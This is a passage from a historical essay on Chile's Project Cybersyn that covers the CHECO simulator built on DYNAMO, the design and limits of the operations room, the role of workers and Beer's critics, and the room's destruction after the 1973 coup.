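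Beer would have preferred a small computer in every factory, which could have warned the managers without sending their figures to the capital, but Chile could not afford them. Because the factories shared one computer in Santiago, each factory's privacy depended on ECOM's staff following the rules about whom to tell.

In 1981 Werner Ulrich criticised Cybersyn for helping workers become more efficient without giving them a say in what the efficiency was for. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, defended Beer using the philosopher A. J. Ayer's comparison of freedom to a space in which a person can move. Freedom then depends on how many obstacles the space contains, how large it is and who sets its boundaries. Thomas objected that Ulrich had ignored the size of the space. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families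 were homeless and half of all children under fifteen malnourished, and producing more would give such people more freedom.

That is a strong reply to Ulrich, but it does not settle who set the boundaries. Thomas answered that the model is neutral, and that Allende's government was not hostile to freedom because it accepted elections that could remove it from power. But voting for president gives workers no control over how long their factory has to repair its crusher.

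*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes Cybersyn as a "feedback architecture" in which many sites supplied data, only selected problems moved upward and people made the decisions. This accurately summarizes the design, but ECOM's routine did not hold problems back in that way.

Beer came to share some of his critics' fears. In April 1973 he warned his colleagues that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if the government adopted them without the rest of the plan. That July he received messages from the political opposition, who admired the project and expected to continue it after Allende without worker participation. Beer found the offer obnoxious, but it was technically feasible because, with every recovery time set to zero, the same programs would have reported each factory's problems to the top immediately.

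## The CHECO simulator and the operations room

Officials could use Cybernet and Cyberstride to learn that a factory was in trouble. Beer intended the other two parts of the project, the CHECO (Chilean Economy) simulator and the operations room, to help them decide what to do.

### A laboratory for policies

Beer wanted the simulator to be "the government's experimental laboratory", as Medina quotes him, rather than a source of forecasts. Its users would run the same model under different policies and compare the results. They could learn from the comparison even if no run matched what later happened.

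The model ran on DYNAMO, a compiler that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had developed. A compiler turns what people write into instructions a computer can carry out, and DYNAMO did this for equations about *stocks* and *flows*. A stock is a quantity that builds up, such as the goods in a warehouse. A flow is the rate at which something fills or empties it, such as deliveries or sales. *Delays* separate a decision from its effect. The computer moves forward in short steps of time and applies one rule to every stock:

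new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

When the size of a stock affects its own inflow, the two form a loop. Suppose, as an invented example, that shops hold 100,000 pairs of shoes, and sell and receive 20,000 a month. Wages then rise, and sales jump to 26,000 a month and stay there. At the end of each month, planners order enough shoes to match current sales, plus a share of the gap between the stock and their target of 100,000. If the stock is above the target, they order less. The table shows the stock, in thousands of pairs, under three arrangements:

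| Months after sales rise | Delivery in 1 month, half the gap | Delivery in 3 months, half the gap | Delivery in 3 months, a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 112.0 | 98.5 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 102.2 |

With the longer delay, planners keep ordering to fill a gap that shoes already on the way will fill, so the shortage turns into a surplus. Ordering for a quarter of the gap cuts the highest surplus from 12,000 pairs to about 2,000. No ordering rule could have prevented the fall to 82,000, because the planners had already placed the first three months' orders when sales rose. A minister could learn this without knowing next year's shoe sales, and it was the kind of lesson Beer hoped for.

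DYNAMO was controversial because *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, had used it to model the world's population and resources, and critics objected that the model's assumptions made collapse almost inevitable. Beer replied in his "Fanfare" lecture that people should not blame the compiler for the models others had written with it. That was fair, since DYNAMO only did the arithmetic, but it meant that CHECO's credibility depended on its own equations.

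Most of the work took place in England under Ron Anderton, an electrical engineer and operations researcher. In Santiago, Mario Grandi led a team that checked Anderton's calculations, questioned him closely about the model, and sent a young engineer to London to study with him. The team first tested the program on Chile's national statistics. According to Medina, the results were disappointing, and Beer's team blamed the long delay in producing the statistics. They took the failure as further proof that the government needed current information.

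Late statistics were a real problem, but a badly built model would also have failed the test, and the team's explanation did not rule this out. *Aprendiendo del pasado*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives some support to the idea that the model was badly built. It describes how the original DYNAMO model was found among papers in Liverpool and converted to modern software, and reports that the model "has many construction issues". It also says that this was probably the first public use of Forrester's method to model a national economy, which would help to explain the faults. The faults mattered even if CHECO was meant as a tool for experiments, because users have little reason to trust a model's comparison of policies if it cannot roughly reproduce the past.

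CHECO never got beyond the experimental stage. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in notes on Medina's book, points out that she mentions no decision-maker who consulted its models. He adds that the models she describes would have been extremely hard to connect to the figures arriving by telex. Daily figures on a plant's output and absences give little information about wages, prices or imports, so faster reporting from factories would have filled only part of the gap that the team blamed for the failed test.

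### Designing the room

Beer based the operations room on the rooms in his "Liberty Machine" essay, and he also had Britain's wartime operations rooms in mind. He asked for "a control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship", but gave the designers no list of requirements. One of the designers, Rodrigo Walker, recalled that a person asked to design a movie theater can picture other theaters, but for this room "there was nothing that one could look at".

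Flores was also president of INTEC, the state technology institute, where he had created Chile's first state industrial design group and put Bonsiepe in charge. Bonsiepe had come to Chile in 1968, after the closure of the Ulm School of Design in Germany, where he had taught. Medina names four of Bonsiepe's Chilean students who joined him at INTEC: Walker, Guillermo Capdevila, Fernando Shultz and Alfonso Gómez. Bonsiepe also recruited recent graduates from Ulm. A separate team of graphic designers, including Pepa Foncea, made the charts for the screens.

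Early sketches showed ten chairs around a shared control panel, or three chairs facing a row of screens. The designers wanted a circular room, but the building made this difficult, so they settled on a hexagon with wood paneling and a brown carpet. Seven swivel chairs faced inward. The team chose seven because an odd number prevented tied votes and because the psychologist George Miller had argued in a 1956 paper that people handle about seven channels of information best. Miller's paper was about what one person can take in, so it was a weak reason for having seven people in a meeting.

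The Chilean designers built the chairs and screen cabinets from fiberglass, which allowed smooth curves. Most of the projectors came from Britain, and Beer's son Simon built the display of the viable system model and sent it to Chile. Visitors often compared the room to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The designers denied that science fiction had influenced them and remembered looking at Italian design.

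Each display had a different purpose:

| Display | Purpose | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Datafeed | Showing flow charts, production figures, photographs and known problems | Slides on one large screen and three small ones |
| Exception and algedonic panels | Showing urgent problems and how far up the hierarchy each had gone | Acrylic labels that an attendant changed by hand |
| Viable system, nicknamed "Staffy" | Keeping the five levels of management in view | A framed model, with two slide screens beside it |
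| Simulation screen | Exploring how parts of the economy affect one another | Magnets that users moved on a fabric-covered metal sheet |

In his lecture, Beer described the screen of the viable system as animated. Medina calls it a framed image and reports that some people questioned its value because it was hard to understand. The magnets served as a low-tech substitute for CHECO.

### Choosing a slide

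Datafeed's screens showed slides from projectors behind the wall, though they looked like computer monitors. Users chose the slides with buttons on the right armrest of each chair (the left had an ashtray and a place for a drink). The large screen listed the button combinations, and the chosen slide appeared on one of the three smaller screens.

Beer counted five knobs for selecting a slide. Each could be pressed or left alone, so one press of the hand gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations, far too few for the 400 slides available to each screen. Two successive presses gave 32 × 32, or 1,024, more than enough. Even without the combination in which no knob is pressed, two presses gave 31 × 31, or 961. The three small screens together could therefore offer 1,200 slides.

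Medina counts ten buttons on the armrest. Three on the top row changed the menu. On the bottom row, one button reset the screens and another held control of them, so nobody else could change the slides. The other five are the ones Beer described. Walker later compared this way of moving through information to hypertext, since users could choose their own path instead of reading a report from beginning to end.

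However, they could choose only from existing slides. No computer was connected to the screens, and Chilean graphic designers had to draw every graph and chart by hand. When a figure changed, someone had to redraw the chart and make a new slide. The charts on the wall could easily be older than the output figures arriving in Santiago by telex, which might be only a day old.

### From a warning to a decision

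If a cement plant's output keeps falling, and the plant, the enterprise and the sector committee each fail to solve the problem in their allotted time, the attendant behind the wall puts up a label with the enterprise's name, the index in trouble and an arrow pointing down. The label goes in the red block at the top of the right-hand panel because the problem has reached the branch level. The yellow block below is for sector-level problems, and the green one is for enterprise-level problems. A red light beside the block shines more brightly for more serious problems.

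An official takes control of Datafeed and calls up the plant's flow chart, its recent figures and the list of known problems. If the cause is a missing part, the group can look for another plant that has one. If it is a shortage of fuel, they can use the magnets to discuss which industries would suffer if cement got a larger share. With a finished CHECO, they could also have tested a longer-term remedy. They then move resources or change the plan. If they cannot solve the problem, they leave the decision to CORFO's top management.

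The green block is hard to reconcile with Beer's rule that higher levels should not hear of a problem while those below still have time to solve it. In the only room the team built, the block would have shown CORFO officials which enterprises were in trouble before the sector committees had failed to help them. The team may have included it with later rooms in mind, since they hoped to build others around the country and a room inside an enterprise would have needed that block.

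### "It exists, and it works"

Beer told the audience of his "Fanfare" lecture in February 1973 that the room "exists, and it works". A prototype did exist, but it could do very little when it was finished at the end of December 1972. It was delayed because the team had struggled to find a suitable space and the British firm Electrosonic had delivered equipment late. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* counts the room among the project's working prototypes by January 1973, but she writes in an earlier article that it never went into operation.

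Allende visited the operations room at the end of December. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* dates the visit to the 30th, and Medina's later essay dates it to the 31st. Flores brought both him and General Carlos Prats, the minister of the interior, who was interested in military uses for such a room. Allende sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button, but the summer heat had affected the electronics. "The projectors went crazy," Walker recalled, and showed the wrong slides. Allende told the team it would be good to have the room working and that they should keep going.

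Cañete telexed Beer on 3 January that the electronics had "behaved awfully", so Beer knew about the failure when he gave his lecture, although the team may have repaired the projectors by then. His claim may have been correct if he meant that the equipment could show slides on command. Listeners would have understood him to mean that officials could use the room to manage industry, and there is no good evidence that they ever did.

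The team also had trouble getting parts for the buttons. The designers had planned buttons 32 millimeters high that moved 20 millimeters when pressed, so that a user could thump one to emphasize a point. The finished buttons were almost level with the armrest and moved only 3 millimeters. Users also found the controls hard to navigate, although Beer had hoped that anyone could sit down and use them.

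### Workers and "the girl"

Beer wrote a speech for Allende to give at an inauguration that never took place. In it, Allende was to say that the government was trying "to hand to the people the power that science commands". Beer wanted workers' committees to use the operations room, and he thought workers should build the models of their own factories, since nobody was better qualified than "the man whose life is spent working in it". The team also planned a simpler operations room for each nationalized factory, with blackboards instead of projectors, where workers could follow the whole plant's production and take part in decisions about it.

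Beca, the interventor at the electrical firm Mademsa, recalled that workers cited the key production figures when asking for bonuses and used them to encourage collective production over individual results. Beca was a manager who supported the project, but the account shows that workers could find their own uses for the figures.

At other plants, many engineers condescended to the workers or dealt only with management, although the project had told them to model each plant together with its workers' committee. They also played down the project's politics to avoid labor disputes. The team prepared training courses, but the coup came before these could show results, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed.

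Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer about this on 19 April 1973. He said he had not met a single manager who was truly motivated by the idea of a revolution in management, and that only a few of the project's own staff understood its concepts. Managers accepted the work insofar as it helped them manage more effectively in the traditional way. Kohn warned that the result might even be more bureaucracy. His letter is strong evidence because he wrote it to the project's scientific director during the work and had little to gain from reporting bad news.

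The coup cut short the training, but it does not explain why engineers who were already visiting factories ignored the people they were supposed to work with. Beer's model did not prevent this, because engineers could draw a correct flow chart from what the managers told them. Some on the team disagreed with Beer about what participation meant. Herman Schwember later argued that workers needed effective channels for feedback at every level, but should learn to accept expert advice, and even demand it, to avoid confusion about their roles. Beer, however, wrote to Allende that workers should learn to make the models themselves.

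The designers chose buttons over a keyboard because few workers, ministers or managers could type. Beer described the choice as a way of removing "the girl" between the user and the machine. Medina argues that this choice shows the team expected men to hold power in the new Chile and counted factory hands, but not women in clerical jobs, as workers. The buttons made the room easier for factory workers to use, but a room for all workers would also have needed places for typists.

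The room also depended on people its users could not see. An attendant behind the wall looked after the projectors and labels and talked to the users by intercom. Foncea and other designers made the charts. Most photographs of the finished room show it empty. The surviving ones with people in them show women and children, although the designers had imagined men making decisions there.

In March 1972, Beer proposed Project Cyberfolk to extend participation beyond the factory. Meters in a sample of homes would let people signal approval or disapproval of political speeches on television. Beer believed the government could then respond quickly to public demands instead of suppressing them, but nobody built the system.

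### September 1973

In August 1973 the truck owners went on strike again. The government used the telex network to find available trucks and open roads, but could not stop attacks on the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. On 8 September, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to La Moneda. Medina says Allende's reason is unclear and suggests that he may have been willing to try anything to regain control of the country. The request shows that he was still interested in the room, but not that the room had become useful.

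The armed forces launched their coup three days later. By noon, jets were firing rockets at the palace, and by 2 p.m. Allende was dead. Espejo and Gabriel Toro, who had become a coordinator of the project in June, left CORFO's headquarters that day with four packages of project documents. Toro later said he had risked his life to save them. Bonsiepe smuggled other papers across the Andes in the back of his car. Foncea burned books and documents on information design because she feared what the military might do to her or her colleagues if it found the material.

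The new rulers first tried to understand the system by questioning members of the team and computer experts who had never worked on it. They failed to make sense of it and dismantled the room. One soldier stabbed every slide with a knife. The military soon had little use for the rest of Cybersyn either, because by 1975 it had adopted a program to sell most of the firms the system was meant to help manage.

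Fifty years after the coup, Medina and two design scholars, Hugo Palmarola and Pedro Ignacio Alonso, created the first working reconstruction of the room. They showed it from September 2023 to January 2024 at the La Moneda Cultural Center in Santiago, beside the palace where Allende had wanted the original. The reconstruction went to Barcelona in 2025 and then to Frankfurt. Artdaily's *Chile's futuristic Cybersyn control room comes to Frankfurt in landmark design exhibition* (2026) describes a hexagonal room of 72 square meters, where visitors can sit in the chairs and watch the working screens.
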